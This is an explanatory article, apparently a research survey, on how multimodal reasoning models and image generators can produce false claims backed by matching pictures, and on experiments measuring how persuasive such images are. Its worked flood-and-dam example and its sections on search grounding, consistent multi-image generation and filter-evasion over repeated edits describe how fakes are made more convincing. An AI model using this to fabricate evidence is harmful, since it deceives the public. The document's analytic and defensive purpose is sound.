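# Visually grounded misinformation from multimodal reasoning models, and the safeguards against it

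## What visually grounded misinformation is, and why reasoning models raise concern

Visually grounded misinformation is a false or misleading claim presented with an image as evidence. The image may be an ordinary photograph, an edited one, or a synthetic one, made wholly or partly by a generative model. Staged scenes and false captions are old problems, but multimodal reasoning models raise a newer concern. These models take in images as well as text and work through intermediate steps before they answer. Many products now combine them with image generators, so a person can ask one system for both a false story and a picture to match it.

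### What a multimodal reasoning model does with an image

The usual design couples a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Those lists enter the language model together with the user's question, and the model then produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*, write the process as

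$$p(Y_{1:T} \mid V, X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(Y_t \mid V, X, Y_{<t})$$

where $V$ is the image, $X$ is the question and $Y$ is the text that comes out. The early part of $Y$ is the reasoning, and the answer comes at the end.

In the formula, each new token depends on the image and on everything the model has already written ($Y_{<t}$). As that text grows, the image tends to lose influence. Gong and colleagues measured this decline in a small model on 500 questions by comparing its next-token predictions with and without access to the image at each point in the reasoning. The image's influence fell towards zero sooner in runs that ended in a wrong answer than in runs that ended in a right one, where it still made some difference late on.

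A model may reason at length about a picture without checking any of that reasoning against the picture. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested this in *Seeing Is Not Checking* on ten open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run). They inserted one false sentence about the image, such as a wrong colour, at the start of the model's reasoning, and counted only questions that the model answered correctly without it. On photographs of everyday scenes, the models recovered the right answer 50% of the time and adopted the false one 46% of the time. With a harmless filler sentence in the same place, accuracy was 94%. When the researchers replaced the photograph with a written description containing the same fact, recovery rose to 86%. Recovery from images was better on charts (69%) and pages of mathematics (78%), where a wrong number conflicts with the printed numbers around it. The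 models had between 7 and 35 billion parameters, and the best recovered on 84% of the everyday scenes, so the average may well overstate the problem for the largest commercial systems.

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the separate history of image generators from the diffusion models that Ho and colleagues introduced in 2020, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. In 2022, Rombach and colleagues reduced the computation required by running the method on a compressed version of the image, and Saharia and colleagues attached language encoders so that a written prompt could steer the result. A generator of this kind renders what the prompt describes, so whoever writes the prompt has to work out what the picture should contain.

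Unified multimodal models combine the two lines in one architecture. *UniPath* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two main designs. Some models treat pieces of images and text as a single sequence and predict the next item, while others add a diffusion component to generate images. The paper also lists five ways such a model can approach a task: answering immediately, describing the image first, reasoning in words, building an intermediate "visual thought", or comparing several visual hypotheses before choosing one. Some commercial generators now also reason or search the web before they draw.

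### Misinformation, disinformation, deepfakes and hallucination

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person spreading it. It includes disinformation, which is spread by someone who knows it is false and means to deceive. The broader term suits this subject because a picture and its caption rarely reveal what the poster knew. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) leaves intent out of its classification of misleading image posts for that reason.

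A deepfake is a synthetic or altered recording, usually of an identifiable person. It overlaps with visually grounded misinformation when someone presents it as a record of fact, but a sexual deepfake can harm its subject even if no viewer believes it is real. Hallucination is a fault in which a model's output states something the input does not support, whether or not anyone sees or believes it.

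The definition also deliberately excludes false claims accompanied by an irrelevant picture, because the picture doesn't serve as evidence. Borenstein and colleagues collected 26,979 posts with images from X, dated January 2021 to January 2026, that users had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's system for attaching corrections. They used a vision-language model to sort the posts by how image and text combined to mislead. Decorative images were among the most frequent types, so the definition excludes a large share of misleading posts with images. The most common type, with more than 7,000 posts, was the slanted image, which gives a distorted impression of its subject, for example because the text exaggerates what the picture shows. AI-generated images appeared about as often as forged ones, such as fake documents. These counts are estimates, because the model mislabeled some posts.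 Two of the researchers checked a sample of its labels and judged 79.3% correct, with less than 60% correct for one variety of slant.

### Five test cases

A real photograph with a false caption, known as an out-of-context image, counts as visually grounded misinformation even though the photograph is unaltered. Borenstein and colleagues found mismatches of place, time and event especially often in posts about armed conflict. A definition based on synthetic images would exclude all of these cases.

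A synthetic picture of a real event counts as visually grounded misinformation when it is presented as a record of that event. Suppose a river floods a town and someone posts a generated image of the flooded high street. The town did flood, but posting the image as a photograph also implies that the water reached the shop windows and that a camera was there, and those claims are false or unsupported. Posting the same image as an illustration would not imply them.

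Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, caused models to misread images by blacking out the parts a question depended on. Given a train timetable altered this way and asked how long a passenger who had just missed the 10:15 would wait, one model answered 15 minutes and another 30, each with fluent reasoning. The correct answer, from the original timetable, was 45 minutes. A wrong answer like these is a hallucination. It becomes visually grounded misinformation when someone passes it on with the image as proof, even if no one involved meant any harm.

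Someone may honestly post a reconstruction with a label, and someone else may mislead people by reposting the same file without it. Whether an image is misinformation therefore depends on how it is presented, which can't be determined from the file alone. A post can also make a false claim while accurately disclosing that its content is AI-generated. Wu and colleagues cite a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. Chinese authorities detained the person who published it, even though the post carried a notice that the video was AI-generated.

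Dismissing a real photograph as fake falls strictly outside the definition, because the false claim is about the image and doesn't rest on it. Borenstein and colleagues put denial of authenticity in a separate category and found it rare. Sometimes, though, the denier points to supposed flaws in the picture, such as a hand that looks wrong or an odd shadow, and so does use the image as evidence for a falsehood. Both versions belong in any account of the subject because they arise from the same conditions. Once people know that convincing fakes are common, anyone caught on camera gains by claiming the image is fake, and researchers call that gain the liar's dividend.

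### Two senses of "grounded"

When engineers call an answer grounded, they mean that the content of the image supports it. Liu and colleagues give this sense an exact measure. Let $\ell(o; I)$ be the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to an answer $o$ when it has the image $I$, and let $I_{\emptyset}$ be a blank image. Leaving the question out of the notation, the score is

$$s = \frac{\ell(o; I) - \ell(o; I_{\emptyset})}{-\ell(o; I_{\emptyset}) + \eta}$$

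with $\eta$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score near 0 means that the answer was about as likely without the picture, which is to say that the model was probably guessing from the wording of the question. A score near 1 means that the picture accounts for almost all of the model's confidence.

In everyday speech, a grounded claim is one with good reasons behind it, but an answer can score high on visual grounding and still be wrong. Even on questions about the picture itself, the score is only loosely related to accuracy. Across four models and 5,000 questions, Liu and colleagues found that the fifth of answers that relied most on the image were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the fifth that relied on it least. The score does not measure accuracy on questions about the world outside the frame. For example, a model may accurately describe the car, uniforms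 and shop signs in a photograph of a burning car in front of a line of police. If a post says that this happened last night, and the picture is ten years old, the accurate description makes the false claim seem better checked than it is. *Fill the GAP* (2026), a paper on training models to reason with internal visual representations, warns in its impact statement that stronger visual reasoning can "make incorrect answers appear more grounded".

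Search grounding, in which a generator looks up web pages or pictures before making an image, widens the gap. Wu and colleagues point out that it can put a real street sign or a correct company logo in an incident that never happened. *A New Dataset and Benchmark for Grounding Multimodal Misinformation* (2025) uses "grounding" in a third sense, to mean locating the false part of a post. From here on, visual grounding means only that a model's statements match what is in the image.

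### Where researchers state the worry

Papers on multimodal reasoning often end with a short statement of possible social effects, and several from 2026 mention deception there. Bai and colleagues write that progress in reasoning and generation can make synthetic images easier to create or alter, which without safeguards "may support disinformation or other deceptive uses". Gong and colleagues list "more persuasive automated content generation" among possible misuses. Liu and colleagues warn against trusting outputs too much because they seem well grounded, and say more capable systems "could also be misused in high-stakes or persuasive settings".

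None of the three studies offers evidence of such misuse or an experiment on it. Bai and colleagues tested accuracy on exam-style questions and the quality of generated images. Their training raised the image-quality score on one standard benchmark from 78.81 to 80.00. The other two teams worked on models that answer in text, and tested them mainly on mathematics, diagrams and charts. None of the teams examined whether the output would persuade a reader of something false.

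The recommendations are also brief. Bai and colleagues propose provenance (a record of how a file was made and edited), watermarking, monitoring for misuse, access controls, and human oversight where the system informs high-stakes decisions. Gong and colleagues also ask for human oversight, but in safety-critical settings, where they are concerned about wrong answers rather than deceptive ones. Liu and colleagues don't name a specific safeguard.

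Such statements can't be counted as independent opinions, because NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives authors a checklist that cites disinformation as an example of malicious use and suggests gated release and monitoring among the possible remedies. Bai and colleagues print the checklist at the end of their paper, a few pages after a statement that mentions both disinformation and access controls. The concerns also vary between papers. The statement in *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026), on a closely related technique, covers surveillance, invasions of privacy and automated decisions but not disinformation. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), which studies how models judge persuasive images, comes closer by acknowledging in its ethics statement that such evaluation could help people make manipulative content. These statements show that researchers find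 the danger plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the worry is an argument with four premises:

1. **Capability.** Multimodal reasoning models can produce false claims and images that fit each other.
2. **Persuasion.** Content of this kind convinces people more than the alternatives would.
3. **Availability.** Models that people can actually get hold of will make it.
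4. **Harm.** People use it, and it does harm.

The first premise concerns image-text coherence, the agreement between a picture and its accompanying text. The premise would be doubtful if testers found that generated pictures regularly contradict their captions, for example by showing the wrong number of people or a sign in the wrong language. It would also weaken if reasoning added nothing to what a person with a false caption could already do with an ordinary generator. Lyu and colleagues found a failure to check false statements against pictures. That failure offers little reassurance here, because it harms users who want the truth but does not hinder a deceiver, who supplies the false statement and wants a picture that matches it.

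Whether generated images are more persuasive depends largely on what they are compared with. They might persuade better than plain text but no better than an old photograph with a new caption, which costs nothing. A controlled experiment with the right comparison group would count against the premise if it found no increase in belief. The premise would also fail if viewers became so wary that they discounted every picture, but they would then distrust real photographs too.

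The premise that people can get models to make false images would be doubtful if models refused such requests, even when users reworded them or spread them over several turns. But refusals by hosted services are only part of the evidence needed, because open-weight generators run on the user's own machine, beyond the provider's moderation. A single capable generator without filters is enough to make the premise true, so evidence against it has to cover the least guarded model that can make these images.

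Harm is the hardest of the four to test. Wu and colleagues separate vendors' claims, documented incidents, experiments and forecasts of harm because a report of one hoax shows that it circulated, but not how common such hoaxes are, and the generator is often unknown. The premise would be weaker if careful searches found few cases with any consequences, or if deceivers would have done as well with older methods. The large number of slanted images in the Community Notes data gives the second possibility some support, but counting posts is a poor way to measure harm, since one well-timed fabrication may do more damage than many misleading charts.

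The premises can fail separately, and the concern changes when they do. Even if generated images are no more convincing than recycled photographs, they could still cause harm through their quantity and the speed with which someone can produce one to match current news. The proposed safeguards also act at different points. Restricted deployment, which limits what a model will make or who may use it, affects availability. Provenance and visible labels affect persuasion by giving viewers a reason to doubt or trust a file. Human reviewers check existing images before other people might act on them.

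## How reasoning about images can make a false claim fit its evidence

A false claim is easier to catch when its picture doesn't match it. For example, the trees may be bare in a scene dated July, or the caption may name the wrong person. The concern is that multimodal reasoning models can remove these mismatches. Anyone can already put a false caption on an old photograph, so the test is how much a model improves the match by reading the picture, planning a new one, or repairing one that doesn't quite fit.

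### Writing text that matches a picture

The most direct evidence comes from work on detecting manipulated news. In *The Coherence Trap*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 441,423 image-text pairs because they thought existing datasets were too easy. Earlier datasets changed the image and the text separately, by fixed rules, so a caption might name one politician under the face of another, whereas a careful deceiver would make the two agree.

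The team started from more than 2.1 million captioned news photographs and kept those with a visible face and a named person. The final pairs come from five outlets: The Guardian, The New York Times, The Washington Post, USA Today and the BBC. Alongside the genuine pairs, the dataset has five kinds of fake:

- a swapped face, with the new person's name put into the original caption
- a swapped face with a newly written text
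- an altered expression or age with the original caption
- an altered expression or age with a newly written text
- an untouched photograph with a newly written text

Qwen2-VL, an open-weight vision-language model, wrote the new texts. After a face swap, it received the altered picture and a corrected list of names, so its story named the person shown in the picture. In one example, the Irish politician Micheál Martin replaces Donald Trump in both the photograph and the text. After a change of facial expression, the model wrote a story to suit the new mood.

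Many detectors rely on disagreement between picture and text. HAMMER, an established one, converts each into a list of numbers and learns to place matching pairs close together and mismatched pairs far apart. A large distance is a warning sign, but it disappears when the fake text matches the fake picture. After training on pairs from The Guardian, HAMMER averaged 74.32% accuracy across the five outlets at telling genuine pairs from fakes.

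Zhang and colleagues' own detector, AMD, averaged 88.18% after the same training. It adds trainable inputs to a small vision-language model, and these learn to pick up traces of editing in the picture. AMD then answers a multiple-choice question about the type of manipulation and marks the altered face. Its average includes The Guardian, the outlet it was trained on, where it scored 91.43%. On the other four outlets, it averaged about 87.4%. General-purpose models with no special training averaged between 22% and 39%, which is worse than a coin toss and suggests that they classified most of the fakes as genuine. The commercial models among them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are now well out of date.

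These numbers don't show that coherence itself made the fakes harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues also trained and tested five detectors on an older dataset with mismatched pairs, and all five had lower average scores there, including HAMMER at 65.45% and AMD at 74.47%. The two datasets also differ in size and editing methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of coherence. The results by type of manipulation are more informative. When AMD was trained on The New York Times and tested on unfamiliar outlets, it scored 57.53 for fabricated text and 71.37 for altered expressions on a 100-point precision scale. A fabricated story paired with an unedited photograph leaves no editing traces in the image.

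The experiment tested detectors and had no human readers, so it provides no evidence about whether people would believe the fakes. It covers only edited faces and false texts, not wholly generated scenes. It supports the capability premise mainly through how the team made the fakes. A freely downloadable model, now old, could repeatedly read an altered photograph and write a news story to fit it, with little human effort per item.

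### Planning, looking things up and lettering

An image generator that reasons can fit the picture to a claim, whereas someone using a fixed photograph has to fit the text to the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning and web search before the system draws, and turns a basic prompt into "a well-researched and thought-through final image". The system can plan the season, the clothing and the state of the ground before it draws, and add convincing details that the user never requested. Earlier generators left this work to the user. OpenAI also warns in the card that the model's "heightened realism" could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events.

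Commercial image generators already offer search grounding. Google's *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model* describes one that retrieves data from Google Search in response to a prompt, and Google's *Nano Banana 2* announces a later model that also searches for images. People who check photographs compare details such as signs and logos with the place and date in the caption, and a search can put real signs and logos into an invented scene. An error in these details still exposes a fake, but correct details now give much less reason to believe that the event happened.

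Garbled lettering used to reveal that many images were generated. Google's *How to use Nano Banana Pro, like a Pro!* (2025) advertises legible text in several languages, including Arabic, and The Decoder reported that ChatGPT Images 2.0 handles text much better than before, especially in non-Latin scripts. With legible text, a generated street scene can include signs that match the location given in a false caption, and a generated notice, receipt or screenshot can state the false claim itself. Wu and colleagues caution that text accuracy still varies with the script, font size and layout.

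Most of this comes from the companies that sell the tools. Their announcements establish that a feature exists, but not how often it works.

### Several pictures of one scene

Generators can also keep a person or place the same across many images. According to Wu and colleagues, Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps up to five characters consistent. Qwen-Image 2.1, an open-weight model, accepts up to ten reference images, so the ability isn't limited to services that can moderate their users. According to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, ChatGPT Images 2.0 can make up to eight pictures in one pass with the same characters and objects.

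Repeated editing has improved too. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says that later edits build on earlier ones without loss of quality, and that the model is better at changing only what the user asks. With older tools, correcting one detail often changed others. When the rest of the picture stays the same, a person can remove a visible mistake and keep everything that already fitted the claim. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* adds that users can change the setting or composition while keeping more of the details, which makes it easier to show a familiar subject somewhere it has never been. Wu and colleagues point out that a deceiver's success with repeated edits also depends on whether the service's filters remain effective over a series of requests.

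Three views of the same accident seem to confirm each other. They do so only if the sources are independent, and probability theory shows why. Let $H$ be the claim that the event happened and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two pictures of it. The support that the pictures give the claim together is

$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg H)}$$

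The last fraction measures how much evidence the second picture adds for someone who has already seen the first. If two strangers took the pictures, they would be very unlikely to show the same false scene by chance if nothing had happened, so the bottom of the fraction is tiny and the second picture adds a great deal. But if both pictures came from one set of reference images, anyone who could make the first could easily make a second to match, whether or not the event took place. The top and bottom of the fraction are then nearly equal, and the second picture adds almost nothing.

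Suppose one picture multiplies the odds that an event happened by ten. An equally strong picture from an independent witness would raise that factor to a hundred, but seven more pictures generated from the same reference images as the first would leave it at about ten. The cracked wall and the red coat match in every frame because they were in the reference images. Extra real photographs add equally little if one person staged the scene and took them all. The source of each picture therefore matters more than how closely the pictures agree.

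### A flooded street and a dam that did not fail

An invented example helps separate what a model adds to a false claim from what a liar can do without one. Someone posts a real photograph of a street under knee-deep brown water after a night of heavy rain, and claims it shows the aftermath of a dam failure above a different town.

| Detail | Old photograph with a false caption | What reasoning and generation can improve |
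|---|---|---|
| The event, town and date | The caption supplies all three | Nothing |
| Real water, light and people | The photograph supplies them | Nothing, and a generated scene may get them wrong |
| Signs of a dam failure | None, because the water is calm | The text can explain the calm as the hours after the surge, or a new picture can show mud and wreckage |
| Shop and road signs | They may name the real town | Lettering that suits the claimed town |
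| Buildings and weather | Wrong for the claimed town and date | Details from a web search |
| Other views of the street | Only what the photographer took | Several views that agree with each other |
| Leftover mistakes | They stay, unless someone edits by hand | Repairs that leave the rest of the picture alone |
| An earlier copy online | A reverse image search may find it | A wholly generated scene has no original to find |

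The top two rows support the objection that putting a new caption on an old photograph requires no AI. This is largely right about the basic deception, in which the photograph shows a real flood and the caption is false. Someone who scrolls past without checking may never notice the details in the remaining rows, so those details may make the claim almost no more convincing to that person.

Those details matter to people who do check. A local resident would notice the wrong buildings, and a journalist would look up the weather or search for earlier copies of the image. Reasoning and generation therefore help a false claim most when someone inspects it. This concern is narrower than "AI makes false claims possible", but it is still worth worrying about because corrections usually begin with the people who inspect. The tools also help when no suitable photograph exists, for example when the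 false claim concerns a particular person or building. Only experiments on people can show whether the extra details make ordinary viewers believe the claim more.

Extra details are also a risk for the deceiver, because a generator can get each one wrong, whereas real floodwater always obeys physics.

### How well image generators reason

How often generators get such things wrong depends partly on how well they reason. *Thinking in Pictures* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this reasoning called RIG-Bench, a set of 2,000 visual puzzles whose answers are always pictures. A model receives one or more images and a neutral instruction, such as to draw the missing cell of a pattern, and has to infer what to draw. In some puzzles it must draw a new example of a concept shared by six pictures, and in others it must apply the same rotation or colour change that an earlier pair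 demonstrates. Other puzzles involve mazes, scientific processes, and scenes to continue in time.

A second AI model compared each drawing with the correct answer and scored it on visual quality ($VQ$), structural alignment ($SA$) and correctness of reasoning ($RC$):

$$\text{Score} = 0.15\,VQ + 0.20\,SA + 0.65\,RC$$

Scores range from 0 to 100. Twelve people rated a sample of 500 items without knowing which model had drawn each one, and their ratings correlated well with the automatic ones (0.766).

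Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview scored highest, at 64.6. GPT Image 1, an older OpenAI generator, scored 43.8, and the best open-weight image generator, FLUX.2, scored 31.3. In a small pilot with 66 of the puzzles, people got 92.9% right. The benchmark left out ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, so the best current systems may score higher than 64.6.

Liu, Huang and colleagues describe many of the failures as "locally plausible but globally illogical", meaning that each part of the picture looks right but the parts don't make sense together. One video model's final frames resembled the correct answers more closely than any other system's output, yet the model scored only 21.6 overall. A false news picture could contain the same kind of error, such as floodwater that has left its mud uphill of the river. Viewers could easily miss it at a glance but would be able to find it by thinking the scene through.

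The puzzles are in one respect harder than deception, because many have a single correct answer, whereas nobody knows exactly what the street in the invented dam failure should look like. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview scored 90.5 on puzzles that required only a matching style, but 34.3 on those where it had to work out how a scene would continue. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview scored 58.7 on the scene puzzles. Showing the results of a dam failure is more like continuing a scene than matching a style.

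Liu, Huang and colleagues also tested directly whether reasoning helps. On 200 of the puzzles, they compared pictures that systems drew straight away with pictures drawn after the answer had been put into words:

| System | Drawn directly | Drawn after a written answer |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 33.6 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview | 59.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3.5 writing, Emu3.5 drawing | 32.8 | 46.2 |
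| Qwen3.5 writing, Qwen-Image-Edit drawing | 37.3 | 36.4 |

The last two rows are based on the same written answers, so the difference between them must come from the image generator. Planning improves a picture when the generator can carry out the plan, as three of the four systems in this test could. This is the best available evidence for the part of the capability premise about reasoning itself, although none of the puzzles involved a false claim.

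### When the reasoning loses the picture

A second objection is that reasoning may reduce coherence. Gong and colleagues found that the image's influence fades, so a long explanation could drift from the picture it is supposed to match.

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model looks at an image again when its reasoning includes a sentence about rechecking it. They let a model reason about an image, then added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its reasoning. At the same moment, they replaced the image with a near-copy that differed in one detail, which changed the correct answer. A model that looked again would notice the change. The team made 800 such pairs, mostly of diagrams, charts and mathematical figures, and tested 15 open-weight models on them.

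Most models kept reasoning as if the image had not changed. The largest model, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly in normal use and 34.1% after a swap. Accuracy fell much less in the version without extended reasoning, from 81.1% to 61.3%. The more of its earlier reasoning a model kept, the worse it did. Swapping the image where the large reasoning model had itself written something like "wait" made no real difference, so the added sentence doesn't explain the failure.

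The models could still see the new image. When a user's message asked the large model to look again, its accuracy returned to 85.4%. In a smaller model, Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on the image, which set how much it influences the next word, and accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. In ordinary use nobody replaces a picture halfway through an answer, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often models go wrong in practice. The researchers also couldn't test closed commercial models, which don't allow the swap.

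Other studies found the same tendency with unaltered images. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight small reasoning models with the models they were built from, and the reasoning versions hallucinated more on five tests of perception. In *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026), Fang, Li and colleagues found that reasoning models gave less attention to the image than their base model did. They also asked five reasoning models to describe 300 photographs, and between 37% and 44% of the descriptions mentioned something that wasn't there. Errors in the reasoning mostly carried over into the answer, and the answer was almost always correct when the reasoning had no errors. All of these models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so larger systems may well do better.

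The text's tendency to drift from the photograph is a modest obstacle for someone trying to deceive. It would spoil some of the output of a fully automatic process that wrote long stories around existing photographs. But a person who reads a story can ask the model to look at the photograph again, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that this usually works. Drift matters even less when the system writes its plan first and then draws the picture, because there is no original photograph for the text to drift from.

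### False descriptions with no deceiver

The same weakness is most extreme when there is no image. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested frequently described images it had not been given and reasoned from details in them. The explanations looked just like those for real images and showed no sign of uncertainty. A user whose upload fails without warning could therefore get a confident account of a photograph the model never received.

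*Mirage Probes* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that such answers are often correct, because a model can guess a lot from the question. That makes the behaviour hard to notice. The paper itself finds that the behaviour leaves a recognisable pattern in a model's internal activity, which might eventually let developers flag these answers before a user sees them.

With a real picture, the risk is greater when the subject is hard to name. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that models convert what they see into familiar labels and then reason with those labels. When no label fits, they produce approximate descriptions, which are often hallucinated. An ordinary flooded street in a small town, for example, has no name for the model to use, unlike a famous bridge.

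Suppose a resident photographs that street and asks a model what happened. Early in its reasoning, the model mistakes a concrete wall in the background for part of a dam. Its explanation is fluent, refers to the photograph throughout and includes a line about checking the image again. The resident posts the picture with the explanation, spreading a false report of a dam failure. The line about checking would probably reassure readers, but they have little reason to trust it, given Shi and colleagues' experiment.

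## Whether images and detailed reasoning make false claims more believable

Experiments measure five responses to a false claim with a well-matched picture. Someone who sees the flooded street with its caption about a dam may judge the photograph real, believe that a dam failed, think worse of the company that runs it, share the post, or act on it by leaving home. Each response can occur without the others. For example, a person may accept the photograph but reject the caption, or share the post without believing it.

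### Photographs that prove nothing

A photograph can make a claim feel true without giving any evidence for it. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, showed students the names of celebrities and asked them to judge quickly whether "This famous person is alive" was true. Other students judged "This famous person is dead". Half the names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work, which didn't show whether the person was still alive.

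The researchers measured each student's readiness to answer "true" with a standard index of bias:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of true claims that the student called true, $F$ is the share of false claims that the student called true, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower $c$ means a stronger leaning towards "true", and someone who calls 60% of both kinds of claim true has a $c$ of about −0.25. Photographs lowered $c$ for both claims, so students were readier to agree that a little-known person was alive when they saw the person's picture, and also readier to agree that the person was dead. For familiar names, the effect was small and not statistically significant.

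Among 92 students in New Zealand, photographs of celebrities explained about 5% of the variation in bias left after accounting for other factors. Among 48 students in Canada, they explained 19%. In a further experiment with 54 students, a few words about the celebrity's appearance and occupation had about the same effect as the photograph. A test with 70 students used trivia claims, such as one about the evolutionary family of macadamia nuts. Photographs made these claims more believable too, explaining 9% of the remaining variation.

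Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) say the best-supported explanation is that a related photograph makes a claim easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. The result with written descriptions fits this explanation and suggests that a language model could produce some of the same effect with vivid details alone.

However, the effect depends on the setting. In *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, it disappeared when each person saw only claims with photographs or only claims without them. People seem to respond to the contrast between the two, so a picture may help a false post less on a platform where nearly every post has one. Newman, Azad and colleagues (2016) found that photographs raised belief in positive forecasts of commodity prices but had very little effect on negative ones. The same limit might apply to the many false reports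 about disasters and attacks, although a report of an event differs from a forecast.

A related early experiment suggested that brain images make the reasoning in neuroscience articles look sounder, but *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a large replication that found little or no such effect. Several replications have supported the basic finding about photographs and trivia. However, that finding comes from rapid judgments about matters in which the participants had no stake, and it concerns belief in a claim rather than attitudes or behaviour.

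### False posts with and without pictures

Experiments on disinformation test this question more directly because they use political claims in realistic posts. In *A Picture Paints a Thousand Lies*, Hameleers, Powell and colleagues (2020) showed 1,404 US citizens false posts, either as text alone or with an image. People rated the version with an image slightly more credible.

Later experiments have not always found even this small advantage. In *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media*, Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart (2025) tested cheapfakes, which are videos altered or misrepresented by simple means, in two experiments with 874 and 733 participants. Participants found the edited videos no more credible than false text or a false post with a still image.

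In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) compared text, AI-generated stills and real footage taken out of context. They showed 982 Americans mock news articles in December 2023. One falsely claimed that a missile had hit flight MH370, the airliner that disappeared in 2014, and another reported an invented peace deal between Putin and Zelenskyy. For MH370, the three formats were equally credible. For Ukraine, the out-of-context video was more credible than text and made people more willing to engage with the post, while the AI image rarely did better than the text or the video.

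Plausible real footage of Putin and Zelenskyy already existed, so a deceiver had little need for an AI image generator in this case. The AI images also date from 2023, and newer ones would probably look more convincing. Even so, the experiment suggests that an AI-generated picture is not automatically more persuasive than an old recording with a new caption.

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, compared the effects of video and text on 7,609 Americans, using 72 political clips. For each message, they randomly assigned people to watch the video, read a detailed transcript or receive neither. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video than if they read the transcript. Video's advantage was much smaller for attitudes and behavioural intentions, where it was no larger than the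 modest difference between reading the transcript and seeing nothing.

A viewer may believe that a politician gave a speech without being persuaded by it. But some false claims can affect what people do just by convincing them that an event happened. If a fabricated picture convinces people that a dam has failed, they may leave their homes even if their political attitudes don't change.

### Believing a video that looks fake

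People can also take in a false claim from a recording they distrust. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed this in *Beyond Credibility* with 802 Austrians in spring 2023. All participants saw a Facebook post with a short video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw an accurate caption with an authentic interview about Christianity in Europe. The other three groups saw a caption falsely claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine.

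Of the three misleading posts, the first used the unaltered interview. The second, a cheapfake, added her voice from other interviews. For the third, a deepfake, an imitator recorded a new statement and an app matched the lip movements to it. The table gives the average difference from the authentic post, in points on seven-point scales.

| Video | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | View of her integrity |
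|---|---|---|---|
| Real video, false caption | −0.42 (not significant) | +0.40 (not significant) | −0.21 (not significant) |
| Cheapfake | −0.50 | +0.78 | −0.31 (not significant) |
| Deepfake | −1.05 | +0.54 | −0.52 |

The deepfake was the least credible of the three, yet people who saw it held the false belief more strongly and thought worse of von der Leyen than people who saw the authentic post. Both effects were about 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. An additional analysis found no sign that credibility explained the effect on belief. Experiments that measure only whether people think an image looks real could therefore miss some of the damage.

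Weikmann and colleagues measured four false beliefs, and the videos had a detectable effect only on the one about von der Leyen. No group saw the false caption without a video, so the results show that the whole post misled people but not how much the footage added. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a separate study by Hameleers and colleagues, in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake.

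### Experiments with newer AI images

In *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026), 20 people aged 20 to 45 rated how credible 1,000 generated images looked. In the main results, images from GPT-Image-2, a recent OpenAI generator, scored highly across several formats that imitate trusted sources of information. The researchers use the term "evidentiary credibility transfer" for the danger that a false claim borrows the look of something people already trust. The ratings describe how credible the images looked, but they don't show that anyone believed the claims or that real photographs with the same claims would have scored lower.

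In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, Bünzli and Eppler (2026) had participants read a call to action with no picture, with a schematic AI image of a disaster, or with a highly realistic one. They asked participants how willing they were to make personal sacrifices for the climate, such as paying higher fuel taxes.

In the first experiment, with 534 people, average willingness to make sacrifices was 4.2 with text and 4.5 with the realistic image, a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations that was not statistically significant. A second experiment with 552 people found no significant difference either. The realistic images made people more afraid, sad and guilty, and those who felt this way were more willing to make sacrifices. But the images also made some people feel pressured, which reduced their willingness.

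A third experiment, with 1,494 people, asked those who saw an unlabelled image whether they thought it was a photograph. Those who suspected AI or were unsure were less willing to make sacrifices than people who had seen only text. The images may have backfired, but suspicion wasn't randomly assigned, and people already hostile to climate campaigns may be quicker to suspect their pictures. The images came from Midjourney, a commercial generator, and their dramatic lighting made some of them recognizable as AI-generated, so current images might arouse less suspicion.

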